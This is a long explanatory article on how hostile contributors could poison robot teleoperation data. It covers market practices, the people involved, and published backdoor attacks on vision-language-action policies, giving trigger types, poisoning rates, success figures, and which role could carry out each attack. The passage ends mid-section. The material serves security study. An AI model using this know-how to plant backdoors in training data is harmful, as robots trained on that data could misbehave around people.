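# Malicious contributors in crowdsourced and paid robot teleoperation data

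## How do robot developers get demonstrations from people they do not know?

Many robots that handle objects learn their movements from recordings of people steering a robot arm through a task with a phone, a headset or a matching set of robot arms. Steering a robot this way is called teleoperation, whether the operator is beside the robot or on another continent. Each recorded attempt at a task, called a demonstration or episode, includes the camera footage and the operator's actions. Companies that build robots need very large numbers of episodes, and they increasingly get them from contributors they have never met: gig workers, agency staff, volunteers, and the employees of vendors, which are firms that recruit contributors and sell the recordings.

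Most contributors presumably want to do the job and collect their pay. Some are careless, and some cheat by trying to get paid for less work than the buyer expects. A saboteur would deliberately record harmful demonstrations so that a robot trained on them misbehaves. Most of the evidence on bad crowd work concerns carelessness and cheating. It applies only partly to sabotage, because a saboteur may be willing to put in effort that a cheat would avoid.

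### What the robot copies

Imitation learning means training a policy, the model that turns what the robot sees into actions, to reproduce the actions in the demonstrations. In the simplest version each moment of a recording becomes a pair: a state *s* (the camera image, the positions of the joints, often a text instruction) and the action *a* that the operator took in it. Training adjusts the policy π until its outputs lie as close as possible to the recorded actions across all *N* pairs, for instance by minimising

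(1/*N*) Σ ‖π(*sᵢ*) − *aᵢ*‖²

The sum has no term for whether the towel ends up folded, and none for what the operator meant to do.

*日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), contains interviews with five data workers. One of them, Zhengzheng, a 26-year-old who teaches robots in Beijing to fold towels, described robots picking up their operators' unintended habits. Zhengzheng sometimes squeezed the empty gripper without thinking, and the trained robot's gripper later twitched in the same idle way. Company rules told operators to start with both hands level in front of them, but some held their hands higher, and the robot's starting pose gradually rose too.

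That is one operator's recollection, without a controlled comparison, but simple arithmetic leads to the same result. Suppose 200 episodes contain the same moment, with the hands above a flat towel, and in 60 of them the operator closes the empty gripper. If open is 0 and closed is 1, the output that minimises the squared error at that moment is the average, 0.3, a partial squeeze that appears in none of the recordings. A policy that samples from the recorded actions would instead close the gripper fully in about three runs out of ten. Either way, the habit affects the trained policy, and it would do so equally if the operator had closed the gripper deliberately.

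The larger systems now in use are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Physics World explains that developers take a model that already handles images and text and fine-tune it on task data until it maps a state, which now includes the instruction as well as what the robot sees, to an action. These models still depend on recorded behaviour, which can be flawed. According to a trade-press article in The Robot Report, teleoperators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth well, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same.

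Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present, so the robot passes every test that lacks the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training demonstrations that the attacker controls. If one hostile operator had recorded the 60 squeezes above, the poisoning rate would be 30 percent.

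Collection methods differ in whether they record robot actions along with observations. Teleoperation records both, because the operator's commands drive the robot. First-person video, or egocentric data, comes from a camera worn on the head or chest and contains no robot actions. Developers still have to work out how to turn human hand movements into actions that suit the robot's body, as Shao (2026) explains in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*. Video also leaves out the exact torque, force and grip that a robot hand needs, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). Handheld grippers fall between these two methods. The worker does the chore while holding a device shaped like a robot's hand, which records its own path without a robot present.

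Precise sabotage is probably harder for someone filming at home than for a teleoperator. A teleoperator produces the commands that the policy will copy, while someone filming affects them only through the software the developer uses to infer actions from the video. With video, the developer also has no original record of actions to inspect.

### The path of one episode

Wang Xiaohua, a 62-year-old retiree in Baicheng, in north-eastern China, records her housework to train robots. Her routine, described in the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *具身智能产业发展打开灵活就业新通道* (2026), shows most of the steps between a task and a training run.

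The customer's needs determine which scenes a vendor collects. A platform then lists household tasks, and a contributor named Wang claims one each day. She wears a headband that records her while she cooks, wipes a table or folds clothes, and the device uploads the recording automatically. The platform's reviewers check it, and the next day she learns how many of her hours count as valid. She is paid at the end of the month. Her recordings go to Jiyuan Zhihang, a data company in Beijing.

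A 22-year-old part-timer in Shanxi, who wore a headset and carried a gripper in each hand, told 钛媒体 that each clip had to last at least two minutes. Reviewers sent back clips with irregular movements, unclear pictures or poor light, and these did not count towards the day's valid time. The company wanted at least three valid hours per shift and an accuracy of 85 percent. It also wanted variety, so folding the same shirt in the same room all day was no use. But the part-timer noticed that some people's sloppy movements still passed review and that there seemed to be some room for slacking. It is harder to establish what a clip would teach a robot than to check, as these reviewers did, that it is usable.

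With a real robot, the first person to judge an episode is often the operator who recorded it. Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco vendor Encord, steers robot arms to pour coffee hundreds of times in a shift. He checks for spills after each pour and deletes spoiled attempts himself, the Miami Herald reported. He considers more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds to be bad data. But some models train on both successful and failed attempts, according to a Denver Gazette article on the vendor Micro1 and its rivals, so a buyer who wants both cannot reject an episode merely because it failed.

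Accepted recordings then need labels. Memories.ai, another San Francisco vendor, uses models to label the actions in its first-person video and link each description to a particular moment, so developers can search for an action instead of watching hours of footage. Rick Zhuang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which works with Memories.ai, told Shao that labels are hard to trust when hands move subtly or hide the object, and that human review is essential in those cases.

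By the time the developer trains on the episode, a contributor, a platform, a reviewer and a labeller may each have handled it, and the developer may not know any of them by name.

### RoboTurk, 2018 and 2019

One of the first systems to crowdsource whole robot movements was *ROBOTURK*, from Stanford University (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). It was designed for the typical worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who was more likely to own a smartphone than virtual-reality equipment. The worker logged on to a website, watched a simulated robot arm in the browser and steered it by moving an iPhone, while the simulation ran in the cloud. In a study with eight students, a bin-picking task took an average of 90 seconds by phone, 79 with a virtual-reality controller and 151 with a keyboard. The difference between the phone and the virtual-reality controller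 was not statistically significant. Distance mattered little, as users in California took 24 to 28 seconds longer per task when working through a data centre in China than through one in Oregon.

The group used remote contractors to collect the pilot dataset, with support from the data firm DataTang, so an intermediary stood between researchers and contributors from the beginning. In 22 hours of system use, the contractors recorded 3,224 demonstrations of two jobs, sorting objects into bins and fitting nuts onto pegs. The researchers kept the 2,218 demonstrations, a little over two thirds, that passed a success check, which tests whether an episode achieved its assigned task. (The paper's separate counts for the two jobs add up to 2,318, so one of the figures is wrong.) The successful demonstrations contained 137.5 hours of movement, so on average at least six people were working at once.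 In simulation, a success check takes almost no effort because the program knows where every object is.

In this first study, Mandlekar and colleagues trained the policies by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward, rather than by having them copy the contractors' actions. They used the demonstrations only to pick starting points, so each practice run began from a state that some contractor had passed through. The policies received a reward only when they completed the task. Without demonstrations they scored 0 out of a possible 1,000 on both tasks; with 1,000 demonstrations the average rose to 641 for the bins and 775 for the pegs. A contractor's bad habits could have little effect on such a policy because it was not trained to match the contractor's actions, whereas a policy trained by plain imitation learning is.

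In the next version, described in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019), 54 remote users controlled three real robot arms. In one week they collected 2,144 demonstrations, about 111 hours, of searching a cluttered bin, stacking cups and bowls into towers, and spreading out laundry. Novices can damage a real arm, so the researchers gave each user a five-minute tutorial and supervised the first hour. The phone app checked that users moved slowly and deliberately, and staff watched the robots and could contact users directly. After the first hour, users could continue unsupervised. These were sensible precautions against clumsiness. A later project, RoboCrowd, opened a robot to the public, but most of the growth since then has come from companies.

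### The market in 2026

The largest public dataset of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours of demonstrations, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* (2026), and large vendors such as Scale AI are trying to produce more through teleoperation, video, and gloves or exoskeletons that make a person move like a robot.

The most closely supervised contributors work on the vendor's premises. The Miami Herald reported that Encord has built a furnished home inside its facility in Hayward, California, where its "pilots" tidy desks and open refrigerators through robot arms, and that it charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data. China does this on a larger scale, with more than 40 state-owned collection centres by the same newspaper's count. Sixth Tone's *Inside China's Robot Training Factory* describes one in Shanghai that covers 4,000 square metres. One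 Shanghai startup employs hundreds of young people in headsets and exoskeletons, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026). The centres are also customers for humanoid robots. China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's total, and MERICS, a German research institute on China, lists training centres among their main uses.

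A developer may not know the people who operate robots on its own premises. *具身智能数据采集员* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), follows a recent graduate who worked for a day as a robot data collector in Beijing. A labour agency interviewed more than 20 applicants in one video call. It asked for their height and weight, because the recording gloves come in one size, and whether virtual reality made them dizzy. It required no degree or experience, and nearly everyone passed except a few who withdrew. The robot company sometimes holds a second interview, but sometimes the agency's is the only one before a trial shift. On arrival the graduate handed over his phone, then spent the day using two hand controllers to make one of about a dozen robots sort blocks and stack paper cups.

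Some operators control robots from other countries. Tutor Intelligence, a company in Massachusetts, has 100 robot arms in one hall and a team that controls them from Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. In Manila, about 60 people monitor robots that restock shops in Tokyo and take control when something goes wrong, which is roughly 4 percent of the time. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that the Japanese robot maker Telexistence passes data from this work to a San Francisco startup that is building fully autonomous robots, so the operators contribute data to a developer that does not employ them.

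By the companies' own figures, the largest group of contributors is people who film themselves. MIT Technology Review's *The gig workers who are training humanoid robots at home* (2026) describes workers in Nigeria, India and Argentina who record chores for Micro1 and similar firms, and raises the question of whether data from private homes is reliable enough to train robots safely. One of them, a Nigerian medical student, records himself making the bed with an iPhone strapped to his forehead. *The foreign gig workers who are training humanoid robots in the US* (2026), a blog post that quotes the magazine, reports that there are thousands of such workers. By October, Hadid (2026) was reporting the same kind of work across India in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*. In China, the retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data in two years and eventually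 to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers, according to the news site Rest of World.

Pay varies a good deal, even within one country and for similar work. The dollar equivalents of yuan amounts below are approximate.

| Work | Pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a robot in Beijing, through a labour agency | 200–250 yuan ($30–37) a day | 虎嗅网 |
| Watching over Tokyo shop robots from Manila | $250–315 a month | Slashdot |
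| Chores with headset and handheld grippers, Shanxi | 120–135 yuan ($18–20) per eight-hour shift | 钛媒体 |
| Filming chores at home for Micro1 | $15 an hour on average, if the footage is good | *The foreign gig workers who are training humanoid robots in the US* |
| Filming chores at home, Shandong | 20 yuan ($3) an hour | Rest of World |
| Part-time collection for Jiyuan Zhihang, company's figure | 70 yuan ($10) per valid hour | 北京日报 |
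| Part-time collection through a middleman | 15 yuan ($2) an hour | 北京日报 |

The figures in the last two rows are closer than they look, because recording a valid hour can take much longer than an hour. Under the Shanxi quota of three valid hours per eight-hour shift, 70 yuan per valid hour would come to about 26 yuan per hour of work. A middleman's margin may explain some of the remaining gap, though there is no evidence that both figures come from the same vendor. Where pay depends on valid time, as it does for Wang, reviewers' decisions also affect how much contributors earn. This gives cheats a reason to study what reviewers accept, and a saboteur could learn the same thing while doing the paid work.

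Company claims about size deserve some caution. Jiyuan Zhihang's chief executive told 北京日报 that the company can call on nearly a million part-time collectors. Memories.ai says that its network recorded more than a million hours of video in its first month of testing, yet the Huxiu article put the world's stock of high-quality physical interaction data at about 500,000 hours at the start of the year. The first figure probably counts raw footage and the second only usable data. Estimates of how much data is needed are even rougher. The Huxiu article gives at least ten million hours for a household robot, while Jiyuan Zhihang's chief executive, who sells the data, gives ten billion for a general-purpose one. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the whole bet on scale remains "very unproven".

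Besides the large companies, there are many small suppliers. Hu (2026) reports in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* that robot companies, data companies and staffing agencies all advertise for collectors in China. Buyers are often anonymous. Memories.ai cites non-disclosure agreements when asked who its customers are, and a worker in Guangzhou told 钛媒体 of recording for months without seeing a robot. Song Yu, a former university teacher who now runs a small collection team in Jiangsu, takes orders for household and commercial recordings. One of the team's batches, several hundred hours long, was wasted because somebody had set a single parameter wrongly.

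## What could a hostile contributor do to the trained robot?

The Jiangsu team lost its batch even though apparently nobody meant any harm. The damage a saboteur could do depends first on which parts of an episode they can change.

| Contributor | Can change | Usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | The robot's movements | Objects in the scene, images, instructions |
| Operator on site or at home | Movements and the objects in view, sometimes the camera position | Instructions, stored files |
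| Labeller | The text instruction | Movements, images |
| Vendor | Every file, and the mix of episodes it delivers | How the developer trains the model |

Someone who uploads a dataset to a public collection has the same access as a vendor. A person who films chores at home controls the robot's movements only indirectly.

The table leaves out whoever trains the model, usually the developer but sometimes a hired service. A trainer is not a contributor, but several published attacks require the powers of a trainer. Some change the learning procedure, and others require access to the model's internal parameters (white-box access). These attacks reveal weaknesses in the models, but they are poor evidence of what a gig worker could do.

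### Degradation, bad habits and backdoors

The crudest aim is to make the robot worse at everything. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *State Backdoor* while testing a different attack. In one comparison, about ten of the 100 training episodes for each task contained random movements. After training on this data, SmolVLA, a small VLA model, succeeded in 69 to 79 percent of normal runs across five tasks, compared with 89 to 93 percent after training on clean data. Careless contributors can unintentionally do the same damage. The developer would at least see it in ordinary tests.

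A bad habit that appears in every run, like the twitching gripper of the towel-folding robots, is hard to teach with a few episodes. Under the squared-error rule given earlier, if a share *p* of the demonstrations contains the harmful action and the rest contain the normal one, the policy learns the average:

π(*s*) = (1 − *p*) · *a*(normal) + *p* · *a*(harmful)

In the earlier gripper example, *p* was 0.3. If a saboteur recorded only two of the 200 episodes, *p* would be 0.01 and the gripper would hardly move. A policy that samples from the recorded actions would squeeze in about one run out of a hundred. A saboteur therefore needs a large share of the data to spread a habit widely, which a vendor may have and a single operator usually does not. Unusual situations may be an exception. If only one contributor recorded a certain kind of drawer, that contributor supplied all the data for it,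 however small their share of the whole dataset.

A backdoor exploits that exception on purpose. Suppose the harmful action appears only in episodes with a green mug on the table, and no clean episode contains the mug. The mug is visible, so it is part of the state, and the policy has two separate averages to learn:

π(*s* without mug) = *a*(normal)

π(*s* with mug) = *a*(harmful)

Neither depends on the share *p*, so in principle a tiny poisoning rate is enough, and the robot behaves correctly until somebody puts the mug on the table. In practice, the model has to learn from a handful of examples to respond to the mug, and then keep up the wrong behaviour over hundreds of steps. More poisoned examples help with both, so the poisoning rate still matters. A careless operator might accidentally create a weak backdoor if a sloppy movement always occurred with the same mug, but only a saboteur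 would choose the cue and the behaviour.

### Five demonstrations in 500

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot abandon its instruction whenever a certain object was in the scene and carry out another task from start to finish, typically picking up that object and putting it on a plate. In their main case, they replaced five of 500 demonstrations with ones that showed the other task but kept the original instructions. They tested four VLA models on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household jobs for a robot arm. They ran each combination of model and task set 500 times with the object and 500 times without it.

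Before training, they used the model's internals to adjust the object's appearance so that the model would respond strongly to it. During training, they kept the many clean demonstrations from outweighing the few harmful ones. An ordinary contributor could do neither, since the first step requires a copy of the model and the second requires control over its training.

For comparison, they ran two earlier attacks that use ordinary training on a mix of clean and harmful demonstrations. GoBA, from *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), uses only an object in the scene as its cue. BackdoorVLA, from *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also uses a phrase added to the instruction. All three attacks used a poisoning rate of 1 percent. The figures below are percentages averaged over the four task sets.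 The last two columns show how often a robot poisoned with GoBA failed at its own task.

| Model | Attacker's task done, GoBA | Attacker's task done, BackdoorVLA | Attacker's task done, new method | Own task failed, GoBA, object present | Own task failed, GoBA, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7 | 10.6 | 75.3 | 94.2 | 30.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2 | 16.8 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
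| π0 | 13.3 | 17.9 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| π0.5 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 80.3 | 73.9 | 10.6 |

The new method's 75 to 80 percent is the headline result, but the GoBA columns say more about contributors. With ordinary training and five harmful demonstrations, the robot seldom finished the attacker's task. It did fail its own task far more often when the object was there, by 61 to 63 percentage points on every model. The object alone does not explain this, because three of the four models failed in only 6 to 9 percent of such runs when they had learned from clean data. (OpenVLA, the weakest of the four, failed in 32 percent.)

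Huang and colleagues also recorded the stage at which the earlier attacks failed. On the two models they examined for this, the robot nearly always went for the trigger object. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, the robot often lifted the object but never released it properly. With BackdoorVLA, it more often released the object but didn't leave it stable in the right place. These runs count as failed attacks in the main measure, but many would be enough for an attacker who only wanted the robot to grab the wrong object and drop it.

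The comparison is not entirely even, because on OpenVLA-OFT the earlier attacks started from the general OpenVLA model, while the new method started from a policy already trained for a long time on clean demonstrations of the benchmark tasks. That extra training may explain some of the gap.

On one model and one task set, adjusting the object contributed more to the method's success than the special training did. The full method reached 86.4 percent, the adjusted object with ordinary mixed training reached 68.8 percent, and the special training with an unadjusted object reached only 20.4 percent. A saboteur with a copy of the right model might therefore not need to control the training at all, which is worrying for the many developers who start from a published model. But the researchers adjusted the object and drew it into the images by computer. A contributor would have to guess the developer's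 starting model, make a physical object that matched the design closely enough and get it in front of the camera. The experiments do not show that anyone could do that.

The group then tested the attack on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, adding two harmful demonstrations to 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. When the trigger, a blue cup, was on the table, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72 of 80. Without the cup, it completed its assigned task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a policy trained only on clean data. A developer would be unlikely to notice a difference of two trials. If the trigger is as common as a cup, someone could also set off the backdoor by accident by leaving one on the table.

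### Ordinary training with more harmful data

The GoBA and BackdoorVLA attacks worked better in their original form, which used more poisoned data. The available numbers are clearest for BackdoorVLA, in which Li and colleagues poisoned 4 percent of the demonstrations and trained three models in the ordinary way. Each poisoned demonstration included a particular object in the scene and a particular phrase in the instruction, and the attacker's sequence of actions replaced the original one. The robot carried out the attacker's sequence in 58 percent of simulated runs on average, from 48 percent on a version of π0 to 75 percent on OpenVLA.

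On OpenVLA, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time with 2 percent of the data poisoned, 75 percent with 4 percent and 76 percent with 10 percent. Huang and colleagues used the same attack on the same model with 1 percent of the data poisoned, and it succeeded 10.6 percent of the time. The two groups used different target tasks and criteria for success, so the gap between 1 and 2 percent poisoning is probably smaller than it looks. Still, the results suggest that an attacker who cannot alter the training process needs to poison a few percent of the data to make the robot reliably complete a whole task. Poisoning more data did not always help the attacker, since success on the π0 variant rose from 28 to 43 percent and then fell to 41.

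Who could do this depends on the type of cue. A phrase alone worked in 67 percent of runs, an object alone in 46 percent and both together in 58 percent. An operator on site can add an object but usually can't choose the wording of the instruction, which leaves only the object cue, the least effective of the three. On one LIBERO task set, the object alone worked in only 5 percent of runs with OpenVLA and 2 percent with the π0 variant. A labeller controls the wording but not the movements. Acting alone, a labeller could attach wrong instructions to genuine recordings, but none of the robot experiments discussed here tested this.

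On a real arm, the version with both cues succeeded in half of the trials, and the robot did its normal job in 60 percent of trials without the cues.

Attacks often succeed less often on real robots than in simulation. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that makes the robot fail whenever a visual cue appears, and argued that it matters most when people pay an outside service to train a model. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack in simulation, the robot failed in at least 98 percent of triggered runs on average with every model they used. Guo and colleagues repeated it on a real arm and got failure rates between 54 and 76 percent. They attribute the lower rates to lighting, viewpoint and background, which change how a visible trigger looks from one day to the next.

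### Triggers in the robot's pose, the command and the image

This led Guo and colleagues to try a trigger that doesn't depend on the camera, the position of the arm's joints at the start of a run. The attacker in their study changes only the dataset and knows nothing about the developer's model, although a substitute model helps in choosing the pose. The researchers poisoned 10 percent of each 100-episode dataset for five tasks on a low-cost real arm, and trained five different models. The robot failed in about 90 to 98 percent of trials when it started from the chosen pose, but its success rate stayed within four percentage points of the usual rate when it started normally.

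Of the published attacks described here, this one is closest to what a remote operator can control. An operator decides where the arm starts and how it moves, and operators in Beijing had already shifted their robots' starting pose by accident when they held their hands too high. But Guo and colleagues produced the harmful episodes by editing stored actions, which requires a vendor's access to the data. An operator would have to perform the harmful movements live, and nobody has tested whether those would be consistent enough for the attack to work. Someone also has to put the deployed robot into the chosen pose. The researchers imagine a maintenance technician doing this, since technicians have good reason to adjust the joints. Few operators would have that access to a customer's robot, so a malicious operator would need an accomplice or a pose that the robot sometimes starts from anyway.

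The study's failure rates may also overstate the backdoor's effect. The attack only has to make the robot fail, and the main comparison gives no failure rate for clean models started from the odd pose, so the pose itself may have caused some of the failures. In one set of long simulated tasks, the backdoor had no visible effect on two of the five models, which failed less often with the trigger (46 and 43 percent of runs) than without it (52 and 54 percent).

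A control like the one missing from that comparison turned out to be important in *!Imperio, smolVLA*. Bühler and Schutera (2026) used 320 clean episodes to train SmolVLA to pick up a Lego brick with a real arm and place it on a black square. Then they added one or three episodes in which a made-up command word preceded the instruction and the robot did nothing useful. They ran 90 trials per model with the word somewhere in the instruction and 30 without it.

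| Poisoned episodes added to 320 | Success with the trigger word | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | about 50% |
| 1 | 6.7% | about 50% |
| 3 | 0% | about 50% |

The first row shows that not every failure can be attributed to the attack, since a strange word in the command cut success by almost half even in a robot that had never seen poisoned data. With one harmful episode, successes fell further, from 25 in 90 trials to six. The robot still moved in roughly the right way but missed. With three episodes, it stopped attempting the task and settled into a fixed position. This is strong evidence that three episodes were enough in this set-up. The single-episode result is less secure because it rests on one training run, one word and one task.

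Bühler and Schutera changed the images, the actions and the instructions, so their attacker is a vendor or somebody who uploads to a shared collection. An operator could not have made all three changes without help from whoever writes the instructions. Setting off the attack is easier, because anyone who can give the robot a command can say the trigger word.

An attacker can also poison the data without changing any recorded actions. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated car race, using demonstrations from a trained driving program. The researchers added a small coloured patch to some of the images in which the program accelerated, altering 2.31 percent of the dataset. A policy trained on this data chose to accelerate in 96 percent of images with the patch, compared with 31 percent for a policy trained on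 clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned policy drove almost as well as the clean one, scoring 839 points on average against 841.

The same study shows how much depends on timing. The researchers could use the patch 100 times per test. Using it at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, but using it when the policy was confident of some other action, for instance in a sharp bend, lowered the average to −4,732. To get that larger effect, an attacker has to watch the policy's outputs and insert the patch into the car's camera image at the right moment, which is far more than a contributor can do after handing over the data. The poisoning itself requires access to stored images, so a vendor would have to carry it out. Choosing among five discrete actions in a racing game is also much simpler than controlling the continuous movements of a robot arm.

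### Safe recordings that produce harmful copies

Teleoperation is expensive, so some developers supplement their recordings with synthetic data from world models. These models predict how a scene will develop, so a developer can feed in frames from a real episode and generate synthetic ones. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker is a malicious provider of teleoperation data.

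The provider delivers episodes of safe, competent work, and a robot trained on them directly would behave well. But the provider has slightly altered the colours of the video frames, and when the developer uses those frames as a starting point, the world model generates something the developer did not ask for. The attacker cannot change the actions or influence the developer's prompts or training, but does need white-box access to the world model. Rathbun and colleagues think this is realistic because training a leading world model takes thousands of processors, so most developers will probably use a public one.

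The researchers tested the whole attack, from altered frame to misbehaving policy, only in a simple simulated task in which an agent has to reach a goal. The policy learned by trial and error inside a small world model, and the researchers had altered 5 percent of the starting states. The world model behaved normally except in those states, where its predictions failed unless the agent took the action the attacker wanted. The agent therefore learned to take that action. In the original simulator, the resulting policies did as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared, and then ran into a corner. A second world model with a different design resisted the original attack, so the researchers had to change their method and raise the poisoning rate to 25 percent.

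For VLA models, only a proof of concept exists so far. The group fine-tuned Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large public world model, on LIBERO and had it generate videos of harmless tasks in scenes that also contained something dangerous, such as a cereal box near a stove, a fork that could end up in a microwave, or a gun in a toy-box scene. They counted how often the robot in the video reached for the dangerous object. The rates below are averages over nine objects, with 20 attacked videos for each.

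| Camera position | Vague prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from the world model's training data | 42% | 26% |
| Same as in its training data | 15% | 4% |

Without an attack the rate was about 1 percent. The averages combine objects with very different rates. With a vague prompt and the unfamiliar camera position, the generated robot picked up the gun every time but the bottle of oil in only one of 20 videos. Developers write the prompts, so they can avoid vague ones, but whoever records the data chooses the camera position and the objects, and can pick those least like the world model's training data.

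The researchers measured these rates by watching the videos themselves, and they counted odd cases generously. In some videos, a cheese grater turned into a steak just before the robot grasped it. They counted this as a success for the attacker because the same movements in the real scene would pick up the grater. They also found that many failed attacks ruined the video in other ways, such as by replacing the scene. A developer who trained on such videos might get a worse robot even where the attacker missed the intended target.

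No VLA model learned from these videos. The generated robots grasped objects in impossible ways, and some objects appeared from nowhere. The software that infers robot actions from video also failed to handle the new scenes. Better world models would remove that obstacle for both developers and attackers.

### Which attacks are open to whom

Sorting the attacks by what the researchers actually changed gives a different picture from sorting them by success rate.

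| Attack | What the attacker changes or needs | Nearest role | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA, Zhou and colleagues | Objects in view, movements | Operator on site | The object |
| Starting pose, Guo and colleagues | Stored pose and actions | Vendor, perhaps a remote operator | Someone who sets the arm's pose |
| BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues | Object, movements, instruction | Vendor, or an operator and a labeller together | The object and a phrase |
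| Command word, Bühler and Schutera | Images, actions, instruction | Vendor or dataset uploader | A word in the command |
| Image patch, Kalra and colleagues | Images only | Vendor | A patch in the camera image |
| World model, Rathbun and colleagues | Images, plus a copy of the world model | Vendor | A visual cue |
| Adjusted object, Huang and colleagues | Object, movements, model internals, training | Trainer | The object |
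| BadVLA, Zhou and colleagues | The training procedure | Trainer | A visual cue |

Vendors are by far the most capable attackers among contributors. They can carry out most of these attacks without an accomplice who handles the data, and they may supply enough episodes to teach the robot a bad habit that needs no trigger. Only one of the attacks, GoBA, is well suited to an on-site operator. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, it mostly made the robot fail its assigned task without completing the attacker's.

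One operator can easily supply 1 percent of a dataset. In the 2019 RoboTurk collection, the average user supplied almost 2 percent of the demonstrations. At a company with thousands of contributors, each person's share is much smaller. But developers often fine-tune a model for one job on a small dataset, and the robot-arm experiments described here that give exact counts used between 100 and 500 episodes. Ten poisoned episodes of 30 seconds each, as in the starting-pose study, take five minutes to record. The three in the SmolVLA study last 45 seconds in total.

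It is unclear whether such small numbers would be enough in a large dataset. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned episodes, poisoning 1 percent of one public robot collection would take about 230 of its 22,900 episodes, by Bühler and Schutera's estimate. If it depends on the absolute number, a few might be enough in a dataset of any size. They cite an experiment in which about 250 poisoned samples worked on language models of very different sizes, but nobody has run the equivalent test on robots.

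None of these studies tested harmful first-person video from people filming at home. The attackers also didn't have to get their episodes past a buyer's reviewers, who might well reject one in which the robot picks up a cup when the instruction says bowl. A remote operator acting alone can change only the robot's movements, and the harm demonstrated by that means is degraded performance and bad habits. The starting-pose attack could plausibly be extended to create a backdoor purely by steering the robot, but nobody in these studies did this.

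## Has anyone done this, and who would want to?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately recording harmful demonstrations to corrupt a robot, though a small or local incident could have gone largely unnoticed. In 2026, the press did report a good deal of cheating for money in the robot-data industry, as well as some workers who had reason to resent the robots they train.

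### Why the lack of reports proves little

How much the lack of reported cases should reassure us depends on how often such cases become public. Suppose someone puts the chance that a saboteur has already poisoned a commercial dataset at 20 percent. If four in five such cases became public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 5 percent. If only one in twenty did, it should fall only to about 19 percent. These numbers are invented, but the lower disclosure rate is probably closer to the truth.

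Sabotage could go unnoticed because a robot's bad habits usually have innocent explanations. Zhou Xinghao, commercial director of a data company in Anhui, gave an example in *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Baobian (豹变). Data collectors tended to blow on their tea to cool it when they picked up the cup. The model learned this as a necessary step, so the robot, which could not blow, paused at the empty cup every time. The collectors meant no harm, but the developer would have seen the same pause if a saboteur had taught it. A backdoor would have no visible effect until someone presented the trigger.

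Tracing a bad recording to a person is even harder. *数采商眼里的具身智能* (2026), in the business magazine Caijing (财经), profiles a pseudonymous vendor, Lao Tai, who manages more than a thousand collectors through housekeeping firms, staffing agencies and crowdsourcing. He said some orders pass through five or six middlemen before reaching a collector in a village.

Some buyers may never look at the data they bought. Many of the Chinese companies that sell robots to data-collection centres later buy back the recordings. Jin Ge, chief executive of the robot maker Lingyu Intelligent, defended the arrangement in STAR Market Daily's *估值泡沫还是真实需求？* (2026), but said it is abused when companies pay high prices for useless data to inflate revenue. A company doing that has little reason to inspect the recordings. Even business partners can be unsure whether data was sold. National Business Daily's *机器人商业订单被指虚假繁荣*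 (2026) reports that the firm leading a humanoid training centre in Beijing said it could not verify its former partner's claim to have sold some of the centre's data.

A developer that found poisoned data might drop the vendor without disclosing the problem. Caijing counted more than twenty robot companies planning to list shares in Hong Kong in 2026, and news of a corrupted dataset would be embarrassing for any of them.

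The lack of reported attacks may also partly reflect a real lack of attacks, since few robots yet do work worth sabotaging. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, got 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue from research and education in the first three quarters of 2025, and only 9 percent from industry.

### Less work for the same pay

Saving effort is the best-documented motive for bad crowd work. For *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2015), Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues paid 1,000 workers 20 cents each to answer a 34-question survey. They left some of the platform's quality controls off so as not to suppress bad behaviour. Of these workers, 432 failed at least one of two easy test questions, and 335 gave flawless answers. Five experts sorted the remaining 665, including everyone who had failed a test question, into the types below. The right-hand column extends the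 types to robot data, which the study did not cover.

| Type | Behaviour in the survey | Plausible equivalent in robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Fast deceiver | Typed gibberish or pasted one answer everywhere | Submits near-identical or meaningless clips |
| Rule breaker | Gave fewer keywords than the question asked for | Moves too fast or lets the hands leave the picture |
| Smart deceiver | Gave irrelevant words in the correct format | Stages clips that satisfy reviewers but teach little |
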